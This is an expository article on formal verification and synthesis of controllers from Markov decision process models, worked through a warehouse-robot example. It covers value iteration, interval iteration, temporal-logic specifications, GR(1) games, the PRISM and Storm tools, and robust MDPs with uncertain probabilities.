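# Verified Controllers from Formal Models, and the Limits of Expert-Built Models

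## What a verified controller is and what its guarantee depends on

A verified controller is a rule for choosing a system's actions that comes with a mathematical proof that the rule meets a stated requirement. The proof concerns a model of the system, which is an explicit description of the system's possible states, the actions available in each state, and what each action can lead to. Researchers have built such models for communication protocols, pacemakers, spacecraft and mobile robots. Given the model and the requirement, a program can check an existing controller or compute a new one. The subject belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software instead of relying on tests alone.

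### Models, controllers and specifications

Suppose a warehouse robot must have at least a 0.93 probability of reaching a loading dock without a collision. It can take either of two corridors from its starting point. The short one leads to the dock with probability 0.95 and to a collision with probability 0.05. The long one leads to the dock with probability 0.70, to a collision with probability 0.02, and back to the start, where the robot chooses again, with probability 0.28.

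| Choice at the start | Dock | Back at the start | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Long corridor | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

This small table is already a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard kind of model for decisions with uncertain results. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define an MDP as a finite set of states, one of them the initial state; a finite set of actions; a function that assigns, to each state and each action available there, a probability for every possible next state; and a set of labels marking the states in which some basic fact holds, such as "the robot is at the dock". The warehouse has three states: start, dock and collision. (The definition wants at least one available action in every state, so strictly speaking the dock and the collision each need a dummy action that leaves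 the robot where it is.)

The "Markov" part is a fairly strong assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robot that has just come back from the long corridor therefore has the same 0.28 chance of coming back again. That may be roughly right if passing workers cause the delays, but it is wrong if somebody has left a pallet across the corridor, because the second attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. The modeller can fix this by adding a fourth state, "at the start, corridor known to be blocked", which makes the model larger.

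A controller, also called a policy or strategy, is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest controllers use only the current state, such as "at the start, always take the short corridor". Others also use what happened earlier, such as "try the long corridor once, and if that leads back to the start, take the short one". A controller may also randomise. Once the controller is fixed, only chance determines what happens in the MDP, so every event has a definite probability. For example, the controller that tries the long corridor once and then the short one reaches the dock with probability 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.95 = 0.966.

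The requirement, written precisely enough for a program to check, is the specification. The usual language for it is temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The warehouse requirement becomes

P≥0.93 [ ¬collision U dock ]

which reads: with probability at least 0.93, no collision happens until the robot is at the dock, and it does get there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a query of the same shape for a robot on a small grid, asking for the highest probability with which it can reach a goal while avoiding a hazard.

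A verified controller is guaranteed to do only what its specification requires. The warehouse formula does not mention time, so a robot that goes round the long corridor eight times before docking satisfies it as well as one that docks at once. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives an example from circuit design. An arbiter is a circuit that shares a resource between two clients, and its specification requires that every request eventually receive a grant and that the two clients never hold grants at the same time. One correct solution ignores the requests and grants access to each client in turn, forever. The algorithm is working correctly here, and a designer who wanted grants only in response to requests should have included that in the specification.

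The word "verified" suggests a stronger guarantee than a 0.93 probability of success. The specification allows up to 7 failures in 100 deliveries on average, so a robot that meets it can still crash on its first trip.

### Synthesis, verification and testing

Verification checks whether a given controller meets the specification in the model. The proof for "always take the short corridor" only has to show that its probability of success, 0.95, is at least the required 0.93. Synthesis starts with only the model and the specification and searches for a controller that works. If the warehouse owner raised the requirement to 0.96, the short corridor would fail, and a synthesis algorithm could return the controller that tries the long corridor first, which succeeds with probability 0.966. At 0.99, the algorithm should report that no controller exists, because even the safer corridor causes a collision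 on 2% of first attempts, which caps the probability of success at 0.98.

Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, describe the two tasks as duals that algorithms solve in essentially the same way, by computing the best or worst probability that any controller can achieve. They use "verification" for a stronger claim than the one above, that every possible controller of the MDP meets the specification. In the warehouse this happens to be true at 0.93, because the worst a controller can do is take the short corridor straight away. The stronger claim is useful when an adversary makes the free choices in the model. They mention a study in which synthesis produced PIN-guessing attacks on hardware security modules. The controller in that study was the attacker, so finding one revealed a flaw.

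Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, and observing what happens. It needs much less preparation and gives a different kind of evidence. If the robot makes 100 trips through the short corridor and docks on 95 of them, the result is compatible with a true success rate below 0.93. Shrinking the usual 95% margin of error to two percentage points takes around 450 trips. Rare events require far more trials. One of Kwiatkowska and Parker's example properties is that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds with probability at most one in a million. Supporting that at 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a single failure, whereas with a model the probability can be calculated.

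Statistical model checking and falsification are intermediate methods. Statistical model checking simulates the model many times and reports an estimate with a bound on its likely error. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) say in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that it works particularly well when the model leaves no choices open and the question concerns a limited stretch of time. Falsification searches for a run that breaks the specification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification is an effective way to find bugs but gives weaker guarantees than verification, because a search that finds no violation may have missed one.

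A proof can cover every possible run of a controller in the model, which no set of tests can do. A controller that always takes the long corridor has infinitely many possible runs, because the robot may return to the start any number of times before anything else happens. Algorithms such as value iteration account for all of these runs without listing them. But a proof covers only the model, whereas even a few trials in the warehouse involve the real floor, the real wheels and the people who work there. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, so a sensible engineer would want both.

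### The form of the guarantee

Kwiatkowska and Parker write that synthesis yields controllers that are guaranteed to be correct, "at least with respect to the ...". Every such guarantee is conditional on the real system behaving as the model describes. The algorithm proves that the controller meets the specification in the model, but it cannot prove that the real system behaves like the model, because its only inputs are the model and the specification.

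Suppose the floor of the short corridor has become slippery and the true probability of a collision there is 0.08. A robot that always takes the short corridor now docks with probability 0.92 and misses the requirement. The proof that 0.95 exceeds 0.93 is still valid, but it relies on a collision probability that no longer matches the warehouse. The modeller can replace each single number with an uncertainty set, which contains all the values they consider possible. The guarantee then holds if the true values lie within these sets. This condition is easier to satisfy than having every number exactly right, but it is still an assumption.

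A model can also omit an event altogether, which is worse than having wrong numbers. The table has no row for a power cut and no state for a robot that has dropped its package, so any proof about the table rests on the assumption that neither can happen. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse delivery robot whose model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because no data from the shortcut showed the forklifts that drive there. A safety proof based on that model would succeed despite the forklifts.

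How hard the condition is to meet depends on where the model comes from. Someone analysing a randomised protocol can copy the protocol's own rules, including the exact probabilities of its coin flips. In biology, however, Kwiatkowska and colleagues remark in their 2025 overview that the mechanisms are often poorly understood, and that researchers use the method to validate a hypothesised model. The model itself is in doubt, and the computed results serve as predictions for testing it. In one study of a cell-signalling pathway, laboratory experiments later validated the outputs of the analysis. A warehouse lies somewhere between the two, since people designed the robot but not the habits of the forklift drivers.

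### Where the methods come from

Dynamic programming is the oldest of three lines of work that led to verified controllers. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) considered processes in which somebody makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the state of the system. He observed that listing every possible sequence and picking the best becomes unmanageable even for moderately long processes, so he looked instead for a rule that gives the next decision from the current state. Such a rule is optimal only if, whatever state the first decision leads to, the remaining decisions are optimal from that state. Bellman called this the principle of optimality, and it lets an algorithm build up a solution one step at a time.

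One of Bellman's examples resembles the warehouse. Someone owns two gold mines and one machine. Each time the machine is used in a mine, it has a certain probability of extracting a fixed fraction of the remaining gold, and otherwise it breaks beyond repair. The best choice at each step is the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman warned that this intuitive rule fails in more complicated processes, for which Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample. This is a decent argument for computing controllers instead of trusting rules of thumb. A few years later, in *A Markovian decision process*, Bellman (1957) studied the long-run behaviour of an equation that came from a problem about when to replace industrial equipment.

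The second line starts with the logician Alonzo Church, also in 1957. *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2007) reproduces Church's statement of the synthesis problem from a summer institute at Cornell: given a requirement on a circuit, written in a suitable logic, find a circuit that satisfies it or "determine that there is no such circuit". Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. The environment chooses the inputs, the system chooses the outputs, and the system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the requirement. A winning strategy for the system is the required circuit. This version has no probabilities, and the guarantee holds for every possible sequence of inputs. According to Finkbeiner's history, the first algorithms needed far too much computation to be practical, and useful tools came only after decades of progress in automatic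 verification and the use of logics that required less computation. One of the first real designs the tools handled was an arbiter for a standard on-chip communication bus.

According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the first algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s and computed the probability that a randomised program satisfies a temporal-logic specification. They were developed because randomised algorithms had proved very hard to verify by hand, especially with several processes running at once. General-purpose tools such as PRISM and Storm followed, which take a model and a specification and compute the probability that the model satisfies the specification. For a long time, users typically wanted to check a fixed design. The 2025 overview reports a clear shift since then towards synthesis, most visibly in robotics.

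### Learning from experience instead

Most of the well-known recent successes in automatic control come from reinforcement learning, which also treats the task as an MDP but does not require anyone to write the MDP down. The learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. It needs experience instead of a model, and in the warehouse that experience includes collisions. A robot learning how dangerous the long corridor is will need about 500 trips through it to see ten collisions. Developers therefore often train the learner in a simulator. A simulator is also a model and can be wrong in the same ways, but it only has to produce outcomes on demand, so nobody has to write out its states and probabilities in a form that a proof could use.

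Delgrange describes a trade-off between reinforcement learning and synthesis. Reinforcement learning combined with deep neural networks scales to large problems, but the theoretical guarantees of learning no longer hold, and the resulting controllers may drift from what the designer intended or break safety constraints. Synthesis produces controllers that are correct by design, but only where someone can supply an explicit, finite model and explore it exhaustively. Delgrange calls the two fields mirror images, with reinforcement learning "efficient, scalable but ungrounded" and synthesis "reliable but rigid".

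This sharp contrast suits a position paper arguing for agents that learn or generate models a verifier can check, but the distinction is less clear in practice. Manganaris and colleagues survey a good deal of work that trains a neural controller first and then tries to verify it, or that uses formal specifications to guide the training. They explain that this is hard because neural controllers are difficult to interpret, perform poorly in situations unlike their training, and can fail on deliberately altered inputs. A high average reward does not rule out these problems, so their account still supports Delgrange's main point.

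### Two different limits

Delgrange's objection to synthesis has two parts. The first concerns the amount of computation required. For a specification as simple as the warehouse's, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states, and three states are easy to handle. But a model that also tracks the battery, the load and the position of every worker needs a state for each combination of these, and the number of combinations soon becomes enormous. Better algorithms and bigger computers help with this problem.

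They do not address the other complaint, that somebody has to supply a model and the model has to be right. Computing power cannot reveal that the 0.05 in the table should have been 0.08, or that forklifts use the shortcut. Conversely, a team with perfect knowledge of its warehouse could write an accurate model that no computer can finish analysing. Most repairs that make a model more accurate also make it larger, and so harder to analyse, as the fourth state for the blocked corridor did.

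## Computing a controller from a known model

We assume for now that the warehouse table is exactly right. The owner wants the controller with the highest probability of docking without a collision. The robot has only one real decision to make, at the start, though it may have to make it several times. This problem is small enough to solve on paper, and a program follows the same steps for a model with millions of states.

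### Value iteration

The value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the goal from that state. The program first assigns the values that need no calculation, which are 1 for the dock and 0 for the collision state. Larger models need a graph search, which assigns 0 to every state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal, and 1 to every state from which some controller reaches the goal with certainty. In the warehouse, only the value of the start remains unknown.

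The program sets every unknown value to 0 and then improves it repeatedly with the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. For each action, the program multiplies each next state's probability by its current value and adds the results, then it keeps the largest total across actions. If x is the current value of the start state, the update is x ← max(0.95, 0.70 + 0.28x).

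| Update | Short corridor | Long corridor | New value of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.9705 | 0.9705 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.9717 | 0.9717 |

The values keep rising towards the solution of x = 0.70 + 0.28x, which is 0.70/0.72, or about 0.972. This procedure is value iteration.

The best action switches from the short corridor to the long one at the second update, because the value after k updates is the highest probability of docking within k trips. If the robot has only one trip, returning to the start is as bad as crashing, so the short corridor is the better choice. With a second trip, a robot that returns can still take the short corridor, so the long one becomes the better first choice.

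The program builds a controller by picking, in each state, the action with the highest total under the final values. At the start, that is the long corridor, with 0.972 against 0.95. The result is a table with one action per state, and no controller can do better for this kind of specification. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) notes that some controller that looks only at the current state always attains the maximum probability. The program can therefore ignore the infinitely many controllers that use the robot's history.

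Ties between actions can make this last step produce a controller that fails. If the robot also has a third action, "wait", which leaves it at the start with probability 1, then waiting has the same value as the start, 0.972, which is also the value of taking the long corridor. A controller that always breaks the tie by waiting will never dock. Kwiatkowska and Parker warn that reading off a controller takes more care for maximum probabilities than for minimum ones, though simple changes to the algorithm are enough, such as replacing the chosen action only when another is strictly better.

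### Checking the controller that comes out

An MDP with a fixed controller is a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. Computing the probability of success in this chain is called policy evaluation. For "always take the long corridor", the equation is x = 0.70 + 0.28x, with no maximum, and the answer is again 0.972. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that policy evaluation is the same as model checking the Markov chain.

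The check is useful even after value iteration because it works for any controller and can measure properties that the synthesis did not consider. For example, the long-corridor controller makes 1/0.72, or about 1.39, trips on average, and it ends in a collision with probability 0.02/0.72, or about 0.028. An owner who pays for the robot's time might prefer the short corridor after seeing the average number of trips.

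The gap between specifications can be much wider than this. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The controller they computed to maximise the chance of winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a controller built for the cherries alone.

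Policy evaluation is also used in policy iteration, another synthesis algorithm, which alternates between evaluating a controller and improving it. If the first controller is "always short", evaluation gives 0.95. Taking the long corridor once and then continuing as before would give 0.966, so the algorithm switches to "always long" and evaluates that at 0.972. No single change improves on this value, so the algorithm stops. Linear programming can also find the value of the start, as the smallest x that satisfies both x ≥ 0.95 and x ≥ 0.70 + 0.28x. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the tools mostly use value iteration because it scales best to large models.

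### Knowing when to stop

Value iteration gets closer and closer to the correct values but never quite reaches them, so the program needs a stopping rule. The traditional rule is to stop when an update changes no value by more than a small threshold, such as one millionth. This works well in the warehouse because the error remaining after an update is only about 0.39 times the last change.

Stopping when an update changes the value by less than one in a million can give a badly wrong answer if the system moves slowly. For example, suppose each time a robot enters a corridor, it reaches the dock with probability 0.0000009, collides with probability 0.0000001, and otherwise returns to the start. If the robot keeps trying, it docks with probability 0.9. But the first update raises the value only from 0 to 0.0000009, so the program stops and reports a probability of practically zero.

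This happens with real tools too. Quatmann and Katoen ran PRISM and Storm on a five-state MDP whose correct answer is 0.75. With a threshold of one in a million, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the threshold a hundredfold gave 0.7497, but a user who did not already know the answer could not tell how close that was. Value iteration started from 0 always underestimates, which is harmless if the number is the chance of success and the owner wants at least 0.7. But if it is the chance of a crash and the limit is 0.73, the tool would wrongly report that the system meets the limit.

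It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that until about a decade ago, the value iteration in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds and had no sound stopping rule, even though verification is meant to provide proof. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) observes that the traditional stopping rule delivers the promised accuracy on most case studies, but users cannot tell from the output whether it has done so on theirs.

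Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege developed in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, solves this by running the same update twice, once from 0 and once from 1.

| Update | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95000 | 0.98000 | 0.03000 |
| 2 | 0.96600 | 0.97440 | 0.00840 |
| 3 | 0.97048 | 0.97283 | 0.00235 |
| 4 | 0.97173 | 0.97239 | 0.00066 |

The true value always lies between the two bounds because the Bellman update preserves order. If every input is at least as large as the true value, so is every output. The program stops when the gap between the bounds is smaller than twice the error the user will accept, and returns the midpoint. A yes-or-no question often needs fewer updates. The first upper bound, 0.98, already proves that no controller reaches 0.99, and the third lower bound proves that some controller reaches 0.97.

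The "wait" action also causes a problem in the upper sequence. The start has the value 1 there, so waiting does too, and the start keeps that value however many updates the program makes. The start and the "wait" action together form an end component, a part of the model that a controller can stay inside forever. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states that both sequences reach the true value if the model has no end components other than the goal and the failure state. The standard remedy is to collapse each end component into one state and keep only the actions that lead out of it, which in the warehouse means deleting "wait".

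Proven bounds can take a lot of computation. Interval iteration needed roughly 300,000 updates on the five-state example. Quatmann and Katoen's method, sound value iteration, also tracks the probability that the outcome is still open after k steps. After one trip through the long corridor, the robot has docked with probability 0.70 and is back at the start with probability 0.28. Since the start is the only undecided state, the eventual probability of docking is 0.70/(1 − 0.28), so the method gives the exact answer after one step. In a larger model this ratio varies between states, and its smallest and largest values give the bounds. On their benchmarks, the speed-up over interval iteration averaged about 20%.

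Errors can enter when a correct algorithm is turned into a program. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a small omission that shows up on only 1 of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set, and that one tool's version of interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also push a supposedly proven bound past the true value. They therefore used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify interval iteration from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code with controlled rounding. The verified program runs about as fast as existing tools.

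### Specifications in PCTL and LTL

So far the robot only had to reach the dock eventually. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express, among other things, a deadline:

P≥0.97 [ ¬collision U≤3 dock ]

This requires that, with probability at least 0.97, the robot reaches the dock within three steps and without a collision on the way. Because of the three-step limit, the program makes exactly three Bellman updates and needs no rule for when to stop. The resulting value is 0.9705, so a suitable controller exists.

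The controller is different, though, because it has to count the trips left. The robot should take the long corridor when three or two trips remain, and the short one on the last trip. Kwiatkowska and Parker found the same effect for a robot on a 3 × 2 grid, where in one square the best move is east if two moves remain and west if only one does.

In PCTL every "eventually" or "until" comes directly inside a probability operator of its own. That makes formulas easy to check piece by piece, but it rules out a requirement about the order of events along a single run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes whole runs, and a probability bound then goes around the entire formula. An example is

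F ( shelf ∧ F dock )

where F means "eventually". The robot must at some point be at the shelf, and after that at the dock.

Suppose the robot can turn left at a junction to reach the shelf or right to reach the dock. It can return to the junction from the shelf, but its trip ends at the dock. A controller that chooses turns based only on the robot's location cannot reliably get it to see the shelf and then dock. If the controller always turns left, the robot never docks, and if it always turns right, the robot never sees the shelf. Choosing at random works only some of the time.

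The solution is to turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the label of each state the robot passes through and tracks progress. Its three states are "shelf not yet visited", "shelf visited" and "done". It moves from the first to the second when the robot is at the shelf, and then to "done" when the robot reaches the dock.

The program then builds the product of the model and the automaton. Each state of the product is a pair, such as (junction, shelf not yet visited). There are nine pairs, of which the robot can reach five. The junction appears twice, once for each stage of the task, so a controller for the product can choose left in one and right in the other without memory. Satisfying the LTL formula now means reaching a pair that contains "done", a reachability problem that value iteration can solve. In the real warehouse, the robot runs the automaton alongside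 the controller, and the automaton's current state is the controller's memory.

Many LTL formulas describe behaviour that never ends, such as G F dock, "the robot visits the dock again and again forever". The automaton for such a task cannot have a "done" state. Kwiatkowska and Parker use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects an infinite run based on which automaton states it visits infinitely often and which only finitely often. The program searches the product for end components in which the robot can stay forever and satisfy this condition. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching one of these components.

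On their grid, the robot can reach a particular goal with probability 0.5. If it must visit that goal infinitely often and never enter a hazardous square, the best probability falls to 0.1, because the better route passes through the hazard. They also tried a compromise, in which the robot must avoid the hazard with probability at least 0.7 and otherwise maximise its chance of visiting the goal infinitely often. The best chance is then about 0.228, and achieving it requires a controller that randomises, moving east from the first square about 32% of the time and south otherwise. A single reachability goal involves no such compromise, so the earlier controllers did not need to randomise.

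The automaton can be far larger than the formula, which limits the size of the problems this method can handle. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the construction to models that give ranges instead of exact probabilities.

### An opponent instead of probabilities

An MDP needs a probability for everything the robot does not control, and sometimes nobody can estimate one. For example, a worker may step into a corridor at any time. Reactive synthesis avoids the problem by using Büchi and Landweber's game, in which the environment is the system's opponent. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) uses a definition in which each state of the game belongs to one of the two players, who chooses the next state from those the rules allow.

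If the system only has to reach a goal, the algorithm is short. It starts with the set of goal states, then repeatedly adds every system state with at least one move into the set and every environment state whose moves all lead into the set. When there is nothing left to add, the set contains exactly the states from which the system can guarantee reaching a goal.

Under this method, no controller exists for the original warehouse, because both corridors can end in a collision and an opponent who picks the outcome will always pick the collision. Without probabilities, a 2% risk counts the same as a certainty. The method therefore suits problems in which rules limit what the environment can do, but it handles random events such as wheel slip poorly. Stochastic games combine the two approaches, with chance deciding some steps and an opponent deciding others. Kwiatkowska and Parker use one in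 which the opponent picks a transition probability from a range, an idea that also underlies robust value iteration.

For a general LTL specification, *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) describes the classical method: translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton, another kind of machine for judging infinite runs, and solve the game that the automaton defines. This takes so much computation that practical work often uses a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language built on GR(1), lists its ingredients as conditions on the initial state, safety rules that apply to every step, and goals that must come true infinitely often. The environment and the system each have their own. The core of the specification is an implication:

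(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

If the environment makes each assumption a true infinitely often, the system must make each goal g true infinitely often.

For a warehouse with a single corridor between the shelf and the dock, the goals could be "at the shelf" and "at the dock", with a safety rule that the robot never enters the corridor while a worker is in it. The assumption would be that the corridor is clear infinitely often. Without that assumption, a worker could stay in the corridor forever, and the algorithm would correctly report that no controller can satisfy both the goals and the safety rule.

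The GR(1) algorithm consists of three nested loops. The outer loop keeps a set of candidate states, initially all states. For each goal, the middle loop works backwards, much as in the simple game above. It collects the states where the goal holds and the system can keep the game among the candidates, then the states from which the system can force a move closer to those, and so on. The inner loop adds states where the system is stuck, provided that it can only stay stuck while one of the assumptions remains false. A robot waiting outside a blocked corridor is in such a state, because either the corridor clears and the robot moves on, or it never clears and the robot has not violated its specification. The outer loop then discards every candidate that failed for at least one goal, and the process repeats until there are no more candidates to discard.

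The finished controller pursues the goals in turn, using extra memory only to track which goal comes next. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives the running time of synthesis as proportional to the number of assumptions times the number of goals times the square of the number of possible variable settings. According to *Spectra*, GR(1) can express most of a well-known catalogue of LTL specification patterns, and engineers have used it for applications including robots and device drivers.

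The implication is also true when an assumption fails, so a robot can satisfy its specification by making one fail, for example by parking across the end of the corridor and trapping a worker inside. As with the arbiter that ignored its requests, the designer must rule this behavior out.

### What PRISM and Storm take in and return

PRISM has its own modelling language, in which a model is a set of variables and rules for changing them. The whole warehouse fits in a few lines:

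```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = start, 1 = dock, 2 = collision
  [short] s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2);
  [long]  s=0 -> 0.70:(s'=1) + 0.28:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=2);
  [stay]  s>0 -> true;
endmodule
```

Each rule has an action name, a condition under which the action is available, and the possible results with their probabilities. PRISM generates all the reachable states and transitions from these rules. The user adds a query, such as `Pmax=? [ F s=1 ]` for the maximum probability of reaching the dock. PRISM returns that probability and, on request, a controller that achieves it.

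Storm reads the same language and several others, and Volk and colleagues also build models for it in Python. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) says, simplifying somewhat, that a model checker returns one of three results, the third being that it ran out of computing resources. For the orchard game, which has 22,469 states, Storm gives a winning probability of 0.6314. Loosening the stopping threshold from 0.000001 to 0.1 lowers this to 0.5815.

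The controller is a long list of states with an action for each, which is hard to read. Volk and colleagues tried to compress the orchard list into a decision tree and by default got one with 15 layers, partly because Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions. They then allowed tests such as "more apples left than any other fruit" and used another tool to search directly for a small tree. Within a minute, it found one whose rule is essentially to pick whichever fruit has the most left.

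In *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM*, Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues applied PRISM to a quadrotor drone that searches a small indoor flight space at the University of Glasgow for objects and carries them to a depot. They took the timings for their PRISM model from a more detailed simulation they already had. The original controller swept a 7 × 4 grid row by row and went back to recharge when the battery fell below a threshold. They kept the sweep but used PRISM to compute when to recharge. The best controller recharged when the drone was near its base, and it cut the expected mission time by roughly 40 to 60% in the six layouts they tested. In one layout, the probability of completing the mission rose from 0.949 to 0.975.

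Some of that gain may be an artefact of the model, which treated the objects' positions as constants. The recharging decisions could therefore depend on where the objects were, which a real search drone does not know. Giaquinta and colleagues saw the problem when they later let PRISM choose the search path as well, because the best plan would then be to fly straight to the objects. Their next model tracked which cells the drone had already searched and gave each remaining cell an equal chance of containing an object. For one object on a 4 × 4 grid, this model had 403,298 states, and PRISM solved it in 1.2 seconds.

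The timing of actions posed a similar problem. In the model of the original controller, the duration of each action was a free choice that represented uncertainty about the environment. Synthesis would have treated that choice as the controller's and picked the most favorable durations, so the researchers removed it. A stochastic game would have separated the drone's choices from the environment's, but the software for such games could not handle models of this size.

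PRISM's output was a list of reachable states with the best action for each. To produce the Markov chain for further checks, the list had to be exported to a file and imported back into PRISM. The list could also go into the search module of the original simulation, but putting it into the drone's own software was still future work.

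## Checking a controller against errors in the model's probabilities

The controllers so far are optimal for models with exact probabilities, but nobody knows a warehouse's probabilities exactly. If the long corridor really leads to the dock with probability 0.66, back to the start with 0.28 and to a collision with 0.06, then "always take the long corridor" succeeds with probability 0.66/0.72, or about 0.917. This is below the 0.93 the owner needs, although the success probability calculated from the original table was 0.972. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) warn that the best controller for an MDP may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these probabilities are far from accurate in many practical problems.

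The owner may still be able to give ranges.

| Choice at the start | Dock | Back at the start | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.94–0.96 | 0 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Long corridor | 0.60–0.78 | 0.20–0.36 | 0.01–0.06 |

The ranges for the long corridor are wider, as they would be if the robot had rarely used it. An expert can supply the ranges, or a program can use recorded trips to compute a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann et al., 2013) gives a method for computing such a set.

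The table is now an interval MDP. It stands for infinitely many ordinary MDPs, one for each way of choosing probabilities from the ranges so that every row adds up to 1. These MDPs form the uncertainty set, and a model with such a set in place of exact probabilities is called a robust MDP. A robust guarantee has to hold for every MDP in the set.

### A game against nature

No program can check infinitely many models individually, so the usual method looks for the worst one. Suilen and colleagues describe the problem as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent called nature. The controller picks an action to maximize the value. Nature then picks the probabilities for that action from the uncertainty set to minimize the value, and chance decides the next state according to those probabilities.

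The modeller turns this into a proper stochastic game by adding a state for each pair of a state and an action. When the robot at the start chooses the long corridor, the game moves to the extra state (start, long). There nature chooses the three probabilities, and a random draw then sends the robot to the dock, back to the start or into a collision. If the controller reaches 0.93 against nature's worst choice, it reaches at least 0.93 in every model in the set. Nature is only a device for finding the minimum over the set, so the method doesn't assume that the warehouse is hostile.

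The Bellman update gains one extra operation:

V(s) ← max over actions a of [ min over P(s, a) in U(s, a) of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of probability distributions that the model allows for action a in state s. Each update now includes a small minimisation, called the inner problem, for every state and action. The computation time of robust value iteration depends mostly on how hard the inner problem is to solve. The rest of value iteration works as before, including the product with an automaton for temporal-logic specifications.

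### Finding the worst probabilities

For intervals, sorting the next states by value solves the inner problem, because nature puts as much probability as possible on the states with the lowest values. Suilen and colleagues give the following procedure for one state and one action.

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, lowest first.
2. Give each of them the lower end of its range.
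3. Subtract the sum of these lower ends from 1. The remainder is the budget, the probability still to hand out.
4. Go through the sorted list and raise each state to the upper end of its range for as long as the budget allows.
5. Give whatever is left to the first state that the budget cannot raise all the way, and leave the later states at their lower ends.

In the long corridor, the outcomes in order of value are collision (0), return to the start (between 0 and 1) and dock (1). The lower ends of their probability ranges are 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, which add up to 0.81 and leave 0.19 to assign. Raising the collision probability from 0.01 to 0.06 leaves 0.14. Raising the return probability from 0.20 to its upper end of 0.36 would take 0.16, so it stops at 0.34. The worst case is therefore 0.06 for a collision, 0.34 for a return and 0.60 for the dock, which stays at its lower end. The return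 probability doesn't reach its upper end because adding probability to a collision does more damage than adding it to a delay.

The short corridor has a budget of 0.02. All of it goes to the collision, which leaves a probability of 0.94 for the dock. Robust value iteration then takes only two updates.

| Update | Short corridor | Long corridor | New value of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
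| 2 | 0.94 | 0.9196 | 0.94 |

The value has stopped changing, and the best action is the short corridor, which guarantees 0.94. A robot that always takes the long corridor has a worst-case value of x = 0.60 + 0.34x, which gives 0.60/0.66, or about 0.909, and fails the requirement of 0.93. Trying the long corridor once and then switching to the short one guarantees only 0.9196, which also fails. Value iteration on the exact table had chosen the long corridor. If the original probabilities are correct, the robust controller docks with probability 0.95, when the robot could have reached 0.972.

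Sorting the next states in the opposite order gives the best case. The long corridor then has probabilities 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, and a value of 0.78/0.79, or about 0.987. So "always long" succeeds with a probability between 0.909 and 0.987, and "always short" with a probability between 0.94 and 0.96. The long corridor may well be the better route, and the robust controller avoids it only because the owner knows less about it. An owner who looks at the best case as well as the worst might decide to spend a week measuring the long corridor before ruling it out.

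Intervals let every number in a row be wrong by its full margin at once, as far as the row's required sum of 1 allows. An L1 uncertainty set instead limits the row's total error. The modeller gives a reference distribution and a distance d, and nature may choose any distribution whose absolute differences from the reference add up to at most d. The worst case again comes from sorting the next states by value. Nature adds d/2 to the probability of the state with the lowest value and takes the same amount from the states with the highest values. With the original long-corridor numbers and d = 0.08, it moves 0.04 from the dock to the collision. This gives the same probabilities as at the beginning of this calculation, 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06, and a value of 0.917.

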